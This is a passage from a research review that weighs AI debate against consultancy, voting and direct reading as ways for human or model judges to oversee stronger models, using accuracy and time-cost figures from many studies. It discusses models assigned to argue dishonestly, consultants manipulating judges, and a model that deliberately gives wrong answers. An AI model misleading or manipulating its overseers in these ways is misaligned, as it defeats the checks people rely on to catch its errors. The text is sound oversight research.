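Michael and colleagues, who used the same dataset, give several reasons why debate helped in their sessions and not in these. Their debates had no fixed length, so a debater who lied always risked the opponent exposing the lie in another round. Their judges could ask questions and never saw the story. A judge who can skim the story may learn more from 90 seconds of searching than from two short arguments, and so pay the arguments little attention.

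Some evidence counts against the number of turns as an explanation. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* reports that judges were equally accurate on one-turn and two-turn debates between trained models. But both lengths were fixed in advance, so the comparison doesn't test what happens when a debater has to expect another round for as long as the judge has doubts.

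The two results can both be right, because the groups also compared debate with different things. Parrish and colleagues asked whether arguments add anything to a brief look and some well-chosen excerpts, while Michael and colleagues asked whether two opposing experts are better than one who may be lying. Nobody at New York University tried showing judges only the quotations that the two debaters had picked, without their arguments. If those judges had come close to 84%, most of the benefit would have come from having opposing people choose the evidence, which takes less writing than a debate.

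Some questions may also be poorly suited to debate. Parrish and colleagues noticed that many were matters of interpretation, such as the mood of a story, where both answers had some merit. The writer defending the official answer had much less of an advantage on these questions than on questions of fact.

### Where extra minutes buy little

More time doesn't always help an unassisted judge. In the one-turn study, Parrish and colleagues tried time limits of 60, 90 and 120 seconds with a smaller group of pilot judges, and accuracy barely changed. In the main experiment, workers who spent longer per question were no more accurate on average than quicker ones.

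People who read the same kind of passage carefully are right about nine times in ten, so accuracy must rise steeply somewhere between two minutes and a full reading. This is probably because many of the questions depend on how several parts of the story fit together, which a second minute of searching for keywords doesn't reveal. Doubling a short time limit may therefore waste part of a budget, and it could be better to read some sources properly and skim the rest.

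On other subjects, such as the physics puzzles that Barnes and colleagues used, even a full reading wouldn't be enough, because a judge who lacks the concepts has to learn them first. We can learn little about how long that takes from experiments that limit judges to minutes.

### More votes, or workers who argue

The spare hours could instead go to more judges. Parrish and colleagues could have paid eight more people to look at the passage for the $3.58 that one pair of arguments cost. A majority vote of nine judges who are each right 68% of the time would be right 87% of the time if their errors were independent, but independence is unlikely when the wrong answers are this tempting.

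Research on paid online work offers a direct test of voting against argument. Drapeau, Chilton and colleagues (2016), in *MicroTalk*, asked workers whether a sentence implies that a particular person lived in a particular place. The rules are less obvious than they sound. A country's president counts as having lived there, but someone who merely works in a city doesn't. Individual workers were right 58% of the time. With costs held equal, the methods compared as follows:

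| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Majority vote | 58% |
| Votes weighted by each worker's estimated reliability | 64% |
| MicroTalk, in which some workers argue | 84% |

The majority vote was no more accurate than a single worker. A majority vote of even five workers would have been 65% accurate if their errors had been independent, which means many workers must have been misreading the rules in the same way.

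In MicroTalk, a worker first answers the question. If an earlier worker wrote a reason for the opposite answer, the new worker reads it and may switch. When most questions are easy, the system can avoid collecting unnecessary arguments by asking for reasons only after two workers disagree.

Argument accounted for only part of the gain. In an early version, almost as many workers gave up a right answer after reading a bad argument as gave up a wrong answer after reading a good one. Accuracy improved when Drapeau and colleagues kept only workers whose written reasons scored well on a formula for the complexity of prose. Showing workers arguments for both answers before they decided did not make them more likely to be right, which agrees with what Parrish and colleagues later found. An argument may be more useful to someone who has already committed to the opposite view and has a specific mistake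 to correct.

*Cicero* (Chen, Bragg and colleagues, 2018) replaced the stored reasons with live conversation. The system pairs two workers who disagree and lets them chat until they agree or give up. On the same task of working out where people lived, this improved the average worker's accuracy by 16.7 percentage points, compared with 6.8 for a single stored counter-argument. On a word-association game with many possible answers, accuracy rose from 66.7% to 98.8%. Matching that improvement on a yes-or-no question would take about 40 independent votes, though fewer would be enough in a game where wrong votes are spread over many answers.

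Those gains are per worker, not for equal spending. Live discussion costs more because both workers have to be online at the same time, and some have to wait for a partner. Chen and colleagues also had to train workers in how to argue, and found in pilots that selecting people by the complexity of their prose shrank the pool and had little other effect. So *MicroTalk* is the better evidence that argument can beat voting on an equal budget, while *Cicero* suggests how much more live discussion could add.

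Neither experiment is quite a debate in the sense used for AI oversight. The workers argued for what they believed rather than for an assigned answer, and both sides could see the same sentence, so neither could quote selectively from a hidden text. Unlike a debater assigned to the wrong answer, a worker who sincerely misread a rule will often give up the mistake when someone points to the rule.

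### Spending extra votes where they matter

Extra votes work better when someone chooses which questions get them. *Get Another Label* (Sheng, Provost and Ipeirotis, 2008), a study of when to pay for repeated labels from fallible workers, found it generally better to repeat labels only for carefully chosen items, based on how uncertain their current labels are. It also found that when preparing each item has its own cost, even labelling everything several times can be a considerable advantage. The same reasoning applies to a debate transcript, since another judge adds only about one minute after two writers have spent 8.5 minutes on a question.

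The abstentions in the two-turn study show how this could work for judging. At the first judgement under the stricter bonus scheme, judges with the passage and excerpts were right on 63.3% of questions, wrong on 13.7% and abstained on 23%. Suppose someone then read the full story for each abstained question, taking 22 minutes each time and answering 85% correctly. Overall accuracy would be about 83%. This would take an average of at most 10 minutes of judge time per question, plus up to 8.5 minutes of the writers' time to find excerpts. Reading every story in full would give 85% accuracy and take 22 minutes per question.

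The calculation assumes that the questions judges abstained on are no harder than the others for someone who has read the story. If that reader were right on only 75% of them, the total would be 81%. Some of these questions may also have no clear answer. Schaekermann (2018) criticises earlier research on argument between workers, including *MicroTalk*, for assuming that every disagreement can be resolved. Another vote, argument or reading would be wasted on an ambiguous question, and an uncertain judge can't always tell whether a question is ambiguous or only difficult.

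## Experiments with AI debaters and human judges

A model can read a 5,000-word story in seconds. When models argue in place of human experts, computation replaces the experts' reading and writing, and most of the remaining human time is the judge's. In the debates between students, the experts accounted for most of the estimated 43 to 165 person-minutes per question, and the judge for 8 to 20. AI debaters could therefore reduce the human time needed for debate several-fold, provided that judges are as accurate with their arguments. In the 2023 sessions at New York University, judges were slightly less accurate, picking the right answer in 78% of GPT-4's debates and 84% of the students'.

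### A trial with equal transcripts

Khan and colleagues got better results soon afterwards with a newer model, GPT-4-Turbo. In their main test, 21 trained judges made 953 judgements on 47 questions and got no feedback on their answers. Each method allowed at most 900 words of expert argument, which makes this the most closely controlled early comparison using human judges.

| What the judge saw | Accuracy |
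|---|---|
| Question and answers only | 60% |
| Consultancy | 78% |
| Debate | 88% |

Debate was 10 percentage points more accurate than consultancy, the same gap as in the sessions between students. It was more accurate both when judges read a finished transcript (p = 0.001) and when they asked questions along the way (p = 0.048). The 60% accuracy for guessing comes from a separate batch of 24 questions, so debate's 28-point gain over guessing is a less precise estimate than its gain over consultancy.

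Equal word counts don't guarantee equal judging time, but judges probably didn't need longer for the debates. When Khan and colleagues surveyed their judges partway through the project, 12 of the 16 who replied found debates easier to judge than consultancies, and 3 saw no difference.

Debate used more computation than consultancy, about $2.30 against $1.30 per session at the prices assumed earlier. These figures exclude the computation used by the model that picked the best drafts, which rated 96 drafts per debate and 48 per consultancy. If judging takes equally long in both, each extra correct answer from debate costs about $10 in computation, enough to pay a judge for 17 minutes at $35 an hour. With students as the experts, the same 10-point gain took up to 5.7 extra person-hours for each extra correct answer.

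### How long a judgement took

Khan and colleagues report "over a thousand hours of annotator time" and 6,476 judgements. If the hours cover all of these, the average is a little over nine minutes per judgement. The ten experiments they list include only 4,314 judgements, and the rest probably include the practice rounds. If the hours cover only the listed experiments, the average rises to 14 minutes. Reading 900 words takes 3.6 to 9 minutes at the two speeds assumed earlier, which leaves some time to think and write the explanation required with each judgement.

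The averages allow only a rough comparison because they combine debates, consultancies and quick guesses from the question alone, and include both finished transcripts and live sessions. If a debate takes 9 to 14 minutes and a guess takes 1 to 2, debate takes 25 to 46 more judge minutes than guessing for each extra correct answer.

A judge who read the whole story to answer a single question would need about 22 to 25 minutes at the fast pace. Khan and colleagues expect such a judge to be right at least 89% of the time, because untimed readers scored 89% on a less strictly filtered set. AI debate therefore comes close to the accuracy of a full reading in about half the time. If the judge had three questions about the same story, reading would take only 9 to 12 minutes per question, and debate would no longer save time.

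Training judges adds a fixed amount of time. The 1,440 practice judgements would have taken at least 220 hours at nine minutes each. That is 14 minutes per judgement if spread over the 953 judgements in the main test, as long as the judging itself took, and about three minutes if spread over all 4,314 listed judgements.

### Questions, longer arguments and more drafts

Judges were equally accurate whether they read a finished debate or asked the debaters questions between rounds. A judge in a three-round debate has two chances to ask a question. If each question takes one or two minutes to write and the next round takes 30 to 60 seconds to generate, using both adds three to six minutes, or between a fifth and two thirds of the time for a judgement.

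The result surprised Khan and colleagues, who had expected questions to steer the debate towards whatever the judge was unsure about. It is also imprecise, because with about 240 judgements of each kind, the 95% interval for the difference runs from roughly −6 to 6 points (calculated as if all judgements were independent). If questions added 6 points, they would take only 50 to 100 minutes per extra correct answer, which many users would accept. The trial shows that questions aren't essential in a debate of fixed length, but they may still be worth the time.

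In consultancy, a model can ask the questions in place of the judge. Khan and colleagues found no significant difference between consultancies where the judge asked the questions and those where GPT-4-Turbo did.

Before the main test, they spent five weeks on smaller pilots, two of which concerned argument length. One used 32 questions and 578 judgements to compare arguments of 80 to 110 words with arguments of 300 to 350. Over three rounds, the longer version adds about 1,400 words, or between five and six minutes of reading at 250 words a minute. Across the pilots and the main test, accuracy for finished debates stayed between 86% and 92%, so tripling the length probably changed it by a few points at most. In the survey just before this pilot, 56% of judges had said that longer arguments were easier to judge. Judges may therefore find longer arguments easier without becoming more accurate.

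The second pilot, which had 16 questions and 318 judgements, doubled the consultant's allowance for the first time. Until then, each round had contained arguments from two experts in a debate but only one in a consultancy, so debate might have won because it gave the judge more to read. Debate still won when the total allowances were equal.

The pilots also suggest a way to save computation. In the first pilot, GPT-4 wrote only one draft of each argument, and accuracy was already within the 86–92% range. At the assumed prices, six single drafts of 150 words would cost about 5 cents per debate instead of $2.30. The pilots used different questions and prompts, so a small benefit from extra drafts could have gone unnoticed. The model seems to matter more than the number of drafts. When Khan and colleagues had GPT-3.5 debate with 16 drafts per argument, judges did worse than in any experiment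 with GPT-4.

In 67% of the debates that judges got wrong, the debater for the right answer had chosen its quotations poorly, and in 25% the judge had misread something or missed key evidence (a mistake could have several causes). Better quotations might help, and they require a better model or more searching, neither of which takes judge time. In 74% of the consultancies that judges got wrong, the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. More computation could make that problem worse, because it also helps the consultant mislead the judge.

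### Several judges per question

Each question had four to eight judgements per method, so Khan and colleagues could calculate how accurate groups of judges would have been. The best of the several rules they tried was to add up the confidence that judges placed in each answer. With up to six judges, this raised debate accuracy from 88% to between 95% and 98%. Six independent judges who are each right 88% of the time would reach 98.6% by simple majority, with ties settled at random, so these judges' mistakes can't have overlapped very much.

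One reason may be that every judge read a newly generated debate, so an honest debater that missed the crucial passage in one debate could still find it in another. Khan and colleagues couldn't tell how much of the improvement came from compensating for careless judges and how much from compensating for weak debaters. The difference affects the budget, because six people can share one transcript if the judges are the problem, but compensating for weak debaters means paying for six debates.

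Pooling six consultancies also raised accuracy, but by no more than about 10 points, from 78% to around 88%, which is the accuracy of a single debate. Six judges who were each right 78% of the time and made their errors independently would have reached 93%. Judges in consultancies must therefore have shared more of their mistakes, perhaps because a dishonest consultant can easily hide the evidence on some questions.

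Even 88% may overstate what several consultancies with the same adviser could achieve. The software randomly chose which answer each consultant defended, so all six judges in a pool would have heard the same side only one time in 32. Most pools therefore included advocates for both answers, as a debate does, although each judge heard only one side.

It may be better to use extra judges only where the first one is unsure. When Khan and colleagues kept only judgements with at least 75% confidence, 65% of finished debates remained, and judges were right in 94% of these. That implies about 77% accuracy on the rest. Two more judges could each read a new debate on those uncertain questions, with the majority of the three deciding. Assuming judges make mistakes independently, overall accuracy would then be about 91% if the new judges find these questions as hard as the first judge did, and about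 94% if they do as well as on an average question.

| Arrangement | Accuracy | Judge minutes | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess from the question | 60% | 1–2 | None |
| One consultancy | 78% | 9–14 | $1.30 |
| One debate | 88% | 9–14 | $2.30 |
| Six consultancies, pooled | About 88% at best | 54–84 | $7.80 |
| One debate, and two more if the judge is unsure | 91–94% (calculated) | 15–24 | $3.90 |
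| Six debates, pooled | 95–98% | 54–84 | $13.80 |

Adding judges only to uncertain questions takes roughly 2 to 5 judge hours for each extra correct answer compared with one debate, while using six judges on every question takes 7.5 to 17. Six consultancies are a poor use of judge time by any measure in the table.

### Claims about which judges already have opinions

On many real questions, judges already have a view before the debate begins and may defend it, whereas few have a view on an obscure science-fiction story. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tested this with 121 claims about COVID-19, such as whether cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical ones. They screened 650 people and selected 34 who held mainstream views about the disease and 34 sceptics. GPT-4o argued in both debate and consultancy with access to scientific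 sources, and judges could ask questions over three rounds.

In 448 debates, judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% before the debate to 70.1% after it. In 448 consultancies, it fell from 61.4% to 60.0%. Final accuracy was again 10 points higher in debate than in consultancy. The difference was large for judges with mainstream views (71% against 56%) and much smaller for sceptics (69% against 64%, p = 0.2). Consultancy lowered accuracy mainly by leading judges to abandon correct answers. Judges with mainstream views switched from right to wrong in 23% of their consultancies but only 9% of their debates.

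Rahman and colleagues recorded an average of about 11 minutes per session across both methods, within the 9 to 14 minutes estimated for the story debates. Debate raised judges' accuracy by only 6.9 points over their own first answers, so each extra correct answer took about 2.7 hours. An extra correct answer took less than an hour in the story debates, partly because those judges knew almost nothing beforehand. Experiments that hide the source may therefore make debate look like a better use of time than it would be on subjects judges already know something about.

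Majority voting might compete with debate here. Five people who are each right 63.2% of the time would together be right 74% of the time if their errors were independent. At two minutes each, they would take ten minutes in total, about as long as one judge spends on a debate. People who share a belief about COVID-19 probably make some of the same mistakes, so the real figure would be lower, but a panel that mixes sceptics with others might keep much of the gain.

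### Scientific claims without a hidden text

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used much stronger debaters. Copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued about ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about, such as mirror life. Each debater wrote three arguments of at most 100 words each. The team divided 507 participants among five groups. In one group, each person answered a question, read a single debate on it and answered again. The other four groups took part in consultancies, in two kinds of discussion, or in a version that ended with a related question. The judges lacked expertise, but the researchers did not hide from them any text that would settle the question.

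Judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after debate (p = 0.028) and fell from 51.3% to 48.8% after consultancy. Reading 600 words takes 2.4 to 6 minutes, so each extra correct answer from debate would take 15 to 37 minutes of reading, not counting time to think.

That estimate is probably too favourable. The judges in the debate group started 10 points below those in the consultancy group, and below chance, so they had more room to improve. The percentages imply that about 92 people judged debates and 80 judged consultancies. Final accuracy was 9 points higher after debate, with a 95% interval of about −6 to 24 points. The result is consistent with the earlier studies but adds little certainty about the size of debate's advantage.

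Carro and colleagues also tested several ways of combining judges. In one, two to four people discussed the question with a neutral coordinator for 3 to 10 minutes after reading the debate. In another, one person discussed it with two AI models. The team also tested votes, which it formed by grouping the answers that judges had given individually.

| Arrangement | Before the debate | After the debate | After discussion |
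|---|---|---|---|
| Single judges | 41.3% | 57.6% | – |
| People discussing with one another | 52.0% | 63.0% | 62.2% |
| A person discussing with two models | 50.5% | 54.3% | 57.1% |
| Majority vote | 43.1% | 62.5% | – |
| Vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% | – |

Discussion among people did not make them more accurate than they had been after reading the debate. It took 12 to 40 person-minutes for three judges and a coordinator. Accuracy was 3 points higher after discussion with models, a difference well within chance variation.

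Carro and colleagues describe voting as the most successful arrangement, with gains of nearly 20 points. Those gains compare votes taken before and after the debate, so they include the effect of the debate itself. The contribution of the extra judges is the difference between the vote and single judges who had also read a debate. Across the two groups that supplied the votes, those single judges were right 61.3% of the time. A simple majority therefore added about 1 point and a weighted vote about 4, and voting apparently used three times as much judge time.

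The judges' confidence was also less useful than in the story debates. Keeping only judgements with at least 75% confidence raised accuracy from 61% to 74%, compared with 94% for the judges who read debates with verified quotations. Accepting confident answers and spending more time on the others would let through many more mistakes than in the story debates.

Some judges in the experiment read a debate on one question and then answered a related question about the same topic. If what they learned carried over, one debate could help with several questions, and its cost per question would fall. These judges answered correctly 58.4% of the time, but the interval runs from 49% to 67%, so it isn't clear that they did better than guessing.

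### Non-programmers judging code

The most direct way to ensure that experts understand a subject better than the judge is to choose one in which the judge has no training. Researchers at New York University tried this in two small pilots with five people who couldn't program, all of whom had judged debates for Khan and colleagues. The judges saw a short piece of code, an input and two possible outputs, and decided which output was right. They could search the web, but on average they opened less than one page per session.

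Each pilot had ten debates and ten consultancies. In the first, GPT-4-Turbo argued about easy programming problems and could not make a competent case for the wrong output. The team stopped after the second pilot, which used harder problems and Claude 3 Opus, a model from 2024. Claude 3 Opus refused to help when the instructions hinted at misleading anyone, and it made obvious mistakes on these problems whichever side it defended.

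Judges did so well in the consultancies that the researchers considered the test invalid. When dishonest consultants can't fool anyone, debate can't improve much on consultancy. The researchers didn't take this as evidence against debate, and 20 sessions per pilot would have been too few to measure a difference anyway. Every cost comparison with consultancy also depends on how well the models lie. If they lie badly, consultancy looks better because it uses less computation, but that could change as soon as a model learns to lie well.

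### When the judge could simply trust the model

In all these consultancies, the expert defended the wrong answer about half the time, whereas an ordinary AI adviser gives the answer it considers most likely. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* uses the term "open consultancy" for consultancy in which the expert chooses its own answer. A user can save nearly all the judge's time by accepting the adviser's answer without checking it.

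Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, measured whether human checking improves the accuracy of a model's answers. They gave 106 freelancers 48 questions each about contract law, evidence law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban. Participants saw GPT-4's answer, knowing that the model was right most of the time, and then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. Half of them also received six suggestions from GPT-4 on what to look up. Participants were right 73% of the time with suggestions and 74% without them, compared with 75% for GPT-4's own answers.

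If everyone spent the planned time, the research took about 1,700 person-hours and gave slightly worse results than accepting every answer from GPT-4. Participants became more confident in GPT-4's answers after their research, even when those answers were wrong. Several said they had concluded that the model must be right because they found nothing to contradict it. The suggestions gave participants more to read but little direction, since subject experts thought only 39% of the suggestions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

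An earlier experiment by the same team came closer to debate. Its 192 participants could chat with GPT-3.5 before answering, and half also read one argument for each answer. Accuracy was 69% without the arguments and 73% with them, while the model alone scored 75%. Recchia and colleagues did not test debates with several rounds, in which one side can expose the other's mistakes, so we can't tell from their results whether such debates would have made participants more accurate than the model alone.

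They also reanalysed a 2022 experiment in which Samuel Bowman and colleagues found that people chatting with a model did better than either people or the model alone. On factual questions, each additional message a person sent was associated with 7% lower odds of a right answer, and people who sent no messages did best. This may be because people ask more about questions they find difficult, but it also fits a strategy of answering when you know the answer and deferring to the model when you don't. That strategy takes very little time, but it stops working as oversight once the model knows more than the person about everything.

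The COVID-19 results show how much the choice of baseline matters. Based on Rahman and colleagues' session counts, judges were right 84% of the time when the consultant defended the right answer and 37% of the time when it defended the wrong one. At those rates, judges would have been right about 70% of the time with a consultant that was right 70% of the time, the same as with debate. With a consultant that was right 90% of the time, they would have been right 79% of the time, compared with 90% if they had simply accepted its answers. Judges who knew that their consultant was usually right might have trusted it more, which would have brought their accuracy closer to the consultant's.

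In the story debates, GPT-4-Turbo was right 92.5% of the time when it could read the story, so accepting its answers would have been more accurate than a single debate and taken no judge time. Pooling six debates would be 2.5 to 5.5 percentage points more accurate than accepting its answers, but would take 16 to 56 judge hours per extra correct answer. A supporter of debate can reply that researchers know the 92.5% figure only because they have an answer key, and that oversight is meant for cases where nobody has one and the model may have a reason to mislead. If a model deliberately gave wrong answers in 20% of cases, accepting its answers would give at most 80% accuracy. A debate with assigned sides could still reach 88%, as long as the model argued equally hard for both.

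## Experiments in which models do the judging

When AI models argue, the judge accounts for most of the remaining human time, so many researchers use a model as the judge too, usually one weaker than the experts. Judging then takes so little human time that they can change one component of a method at a time. For example, in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had two judge models assess 976 programming problems in four formats, under two sets of instructions, for a total of about 15,600 judgements. At the nine minutes estimated earlier for a human judgement, people would have needed about 2,300 hours, and nobody could have judged a transcript a second time unaffected by the first.

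Software can also record exactly how many tokens each part of a method uses, but token counts don't measure how long a person would take. A model uses about the same number of tokens to read an easy sentence as a difficult inference of the same length, while a person may spend a few seconds on the first and several minutes on the second.

Models also make different mistakes from people. Kenton and colleagues examined 12 debates about synthetic logic puzzles in which their strongest judge, Gemini 1.5 Pro, picked the wrong answer. In 11, the judge made a logical error, often after the losing debater had pointed out the flaw in the other side's argument. An attentive person might have accepted the correction. Carro and colleagues, whose human results appear in the previous section, report that people corrected their judgements through debate but weaker AI models did not. A model judge's accuracy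 is therefore weak evidence of how accurate a person would be.

### How the result depends on the task

Kenton and colleagues sampled 128 questions from each of nine question sets. Gemini 1.5 Pro argued in every debate and consultancy. The judges were Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Pro, although only the last could handle images.

| Type of task | Debate compared with consultancy | Debate compared with the judge answering alone |
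|---|---|---|
| Hidden text (three sets) | More accurate | More accurate than a judge without the text, except with Gemma 7B; less accurate than a judge with the text |
| Same material for everyone (five sets) | More accurate | More accurate with GPT-3.5 (p = 0.037), no clear difference with Gemini 1.0 Pro (p = 0.1), less accurate with Gemma 7B and Gemini 1.5 Pro |
| Images (one set) | More accurate | No clear difference (p = 0.11) |

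Kenton and colleagues consider GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro the most informative judges for the questions without a hidden text. Gemma 7B was probably too weak to benefit much from an argument, and Gemini 1.5 Pro had no stronger expert to help it. If those two judges are the most informative, debate has at most a small advantage when the judge can see everything the experts see.

Some of the advantage on hidden texts may come from the quotations rather than the arguments. Kenton and colleagues note that judges in Khan and colleagues' study were more accurate with verified quotations alone than with quotations and arguments together. This fits what Parrish and colleagues found when they gave people excerpts.

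The experiments could have used much less computation. In each of three rounds, each debater wrote four drafts and a model picked the most persuasive. Including the final judgement, each debate took 31 model calls, compared with one for a direct answer. Kenton and colleagues found no significant effect from reducing three rounds to one, and no substantial loss from writing one draft instead of four. If both reductions can be combined, a debate needs only three calls. The multiple of 8 to 10 that Mowshowitz relayed lies between these two figures.

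On questions without a hidden text, debate isn't clearly worth even three calls, because the judge could instead answer the question three times and take a majority vote. Kenton and colleagues didn't run that comparison, and the vote would help only if the judge's errors varied between attempts.

### Letting the expert choose its answer

Because consultancy with assigned answers is a weak baseline, Kenton and colleagues also analysed the cases in which the expert was assigned the answer it would have chosen. These cases give results for open consultancy and for a version of debate in which one expert defends its own choice and the other opposes it. The expert chose correctly on 88% of questions about hidden texts, 84% of those with shared material and 71% of those with images.

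In open consultancy, judges believed the expert about as often when it was wrong as when it was right. When an opponent argued against the expert, judges were somewhat less accurate if the expert had chosen correctly and much more accurate if it hadn't. The better method therefore depends on how often the expert is right.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that judges in open consultancy pick the right answer 95% of the time when the expert is right and 20% when it is wrong. In debate, where the expert faces an opponent, these figures are 85% and 55%. If the expert is right 88% of the time, open consultancy is 86% accurate and debate is 81% accurate. If the expert is right 71% of the time, open consultancy is 73% accurate and debate is 76% accurate. The methods tie when the expert is right about 78% of the time. Above that point, open consultancy is more accurate, and it needs only one expert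 instead of two.

Average accuracy doesn't show how often a judge catches the expert's mistakes, which matters for training. If a judge approves nearly everything the expert chooses, a model trained on those approvals will learn to repeat its own mistakes. A developer might accept lower overall accuracy to catch more of these mistakes.

### Hearing both sides without a debate

In debate, unlike consultancy, the judge hears two sides, can compare them directly, and sees each side answer the other. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* separates these differences with two more baselines. In ensembled consultancy, the judge separately assesses one consultancy for each answer, and the researchers average the two results. In double consultancy, the judge reads both consultants' speeches together, but neither consultant has seen the other's.

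The experiment used 433 hard questions about hidden stories. The experts were versions of Llama 3 8B, a small open model, and the judge was a version of GPT-4-Turbo further trained on human judgements. That training also addressed the original model's bias towards agreeing with consultants, which it had done 72% of the time. Each expert gave two speeches.

| Method | Speeches | Separate judgements | Accuracy |
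|---|---|---|---|
| Single consultancy | 2 | 1 | 68% |
| Ensembled consultancy | 4 | 2 | 72% |
| Double consultancy | 4 | 1 | 75% |
| Debate | 4 | 1 | 77% |

Judges were 9 points more accurate with debate than with single consultancy. Hearing the other side accounts for 4 of those points, seeing both sides together for 3, and everything else for 2. The last 2 points may come from training rather than rebuttal, because the debaters were trained to win debates and the consultants to win consultancies. Judges were also as accurate on debates with one speech per side as on longer ones. A debate that short has the same number of speeches as a single consultancy with two, and judges are about 9 points more accurate with it.

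This is also one of the few studies from which we can calculate the up-front human time needed to train debaters. Training used about 20,000 judged transcripts over two rounds (1,252 questions, two debates per question and four versions of each debate in each round). At nine minutes each, people would have needed 3,000 hours to judge them. The researchers instead used the model judge, which had learned from 1,611 human judgements, or about 240 hours of work at the same speed. *AI safety via debate* proposed a similar reward predictor in 2018. Training raised accuracy in debate by 4 points but had no clear effect in consultancy.

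### The agent score difference

Should researchers compare debate and consultancy by judge accuracy at all? Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, argue that they shouldn't. Their clearest example is a judge who believes whatever the expert says. If the expert is usually honest, this judge will be highly accurate while providing no oversight. They propose measuring how much better an expert does by telling the truth than by lying. The agent score difference is

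log t − log f

where t is the probability the judge gives to the true answer after an expert has argued for it, and f is the probability the judge gives to the false answer after an expert has argued for that one. If t is 0.8 and f is 0.6, the score is log 0.8 − log 0.6, or about 0.29. A judge who believes everything has t = f = 1 and scores zero.

In a debate between identical experts who speak simultaneously, t and f come from the same transcript, so f is 1 − t. In consultancy, they come from different conversations and needn't add up to 1.

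Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues use the logarithm to explain the idea, but prefer a version based on squared errors for their experiments because logarithms can become infinite. As printed, that version simplifies to 2(t − f). The table compares both versions with the average probability that the judge assigns to the right answer when experts defend each answer half the time.

| Invented case | t | f | Average probability on the right answer | Log version | Squared-error version |
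|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy, trusting judge | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.4 |
| Consultancy, sceptical judge | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.51 | 0.4 |
| Debate | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.41 | 0.4 |
| Judge who believes everything | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

The squared-error version always ranks methods in the same order as the average probability. So it isn't a mistake to compare debate with consultancy by that probability, as long as consultants defend each answer equally often. The objection is much stronger against open consultancy, where accuracy depends on how honest the expert already is. The log version gives a different ranking, but it also scores the sceptical judge much higher than the trusting one, even though the gap between truth and lies is 0.2 for both.

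In a small experiment with 100 primary-school mathematics questions, the experts had calculators and the judge, GPT-4o-mini, did not. Debate had the highest agent score difference. Consultancy scored lower than a judge working alone, and lower than a version in which the judge read one argument and couldn't ask questions. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues suspect that talking to the judge gives a consultant more chances to manipulate it. If so, the extra model calls needed for a conversation make the judging worse, at least with this judge.

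These choices also affect what counts as a fair budget. A single consultancy has half as many speeches as a debate with the same number of rounds. The unused budget could go towards a consultant for the other side, which would make it an ensembled consultancy. Double consultancy matches debate in both the number of speeches and the amount the judge reads, so it is the fairest test of whether rebuttal helps. A judge working alone needs no expert and could use the whole budget of a debate for repeated attempts.

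In the table, moving from the trusting judge's consultancy to debate gains 0.12 on the log version of the score and nothing on the other, so whether the second expert is worth adding also depends on which version is used.

### What each stage of a debate adds

Elasky and colleagues measured the value of each stage on programming problems and on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles that require inferring a rule from examples. One expert, the proposer, writes a solution. The other, the critic, says whether it agrees, and the judge decides whether the solution is correct. This isn't quite debate as defined earlier, because the critic may agree and neither expert has to defend an answer it thinks is wrong.

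They report macro-F1 instead of accuracy. For the verdict "correct", F1 combines the share of the judge's "correct" verdicts that are right with the share of correct solutions that the judge identifies. Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores for "correct" and "incorrect". The stronger model in the table below solved 74% of the programming problems, so a judge who approved every solution would be 74% accurate but would have a macro-F1 of only 0.42, because the judge would never detect an incorrect solution.

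The table shows the programming results with Qwen3.5-122B as both experts. The smaller judge is Qwen3.5-35B, which solved 65% of the problems when it answered them directly. The larger judge is the same model as the experts. The design determines the number of calls, which includes those for the solution and the verdict.

| What the judge saw | Calls | Smaller judge | Smaller judge, simpler instructions | Larger judge | Larger judge, simpler instructions |
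|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solution only | 2 | 0.661 | 0.746 | 0.801 | 0.788 |
| Solution and proposer's defence (consultancy) | 4 | 0.692 | 0.774 | 0.805 | 0.820 |
| Solution and critic's opening | 3 | 0.846 | 0.847 | 0.847 | 0.846 |
| Full debate | 7 | 0.833 | 0.847 | 0.837 | 0.839 |

With the smaller judge and the original instructions, two speeches in the proposer's defence raise the score by 3 points over showing the judge the solution alone. One opening from the critic raises it by 18.5. The other four speeches of a full debate add no measurable improvement, so Elasky and colleagues suggest stopping after the critic's opening. Their main results don't include token counts. The number of calls is only a rough substitute because later speakers have to read everything that came before, which makes the four extra speeches look even less worthwhile.

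Part of debate's advantage came from a badly chosen prompt. The original instructions told the judge to distrust the proposer's defence and to work through an example of its own. Removing these and two other clauses raised consultancy's score by 8 points, without any additional calls, and cut debate's advantage from 14 points to 7. With the larger judge as well, the advantage was 2 points, too small to distinguish from chance. But the simpler instructions lowered the scores of another judge, gpt-oss-20B, by 2 to 7 points.

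Elasky and colleagues tested five pairings of experts and judges. Debate beat consultancy by 14 to 16 points in three of them, including both pairings on the visual puzzles. In the other two, the difference was at most about a point, and the experiments were large enough to show that an advantage of more than 3 to 5 points is unlikely.

The pairings that succeeded were those in which the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. In one failed pairing, the judge checked the solution itself in 67–82% of its correct verdicts when it had no critic, but in only 16–31% when it had one. Five pairings are too few to establish a general rule, but a developer could test both conditions on a small sample before paying for thousands of debates.

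The successes are hard to interpret as oversight because, wherever debate helped, the judge's score was within 3 points of the critic's. A developer who trusted the critic could use its verdict directly and skip the call to the judge. The judge is worth including when the critic might be lying, but these critics weren't instructed to mislead, so the experiment doesn't show how well the judge would resist deception.

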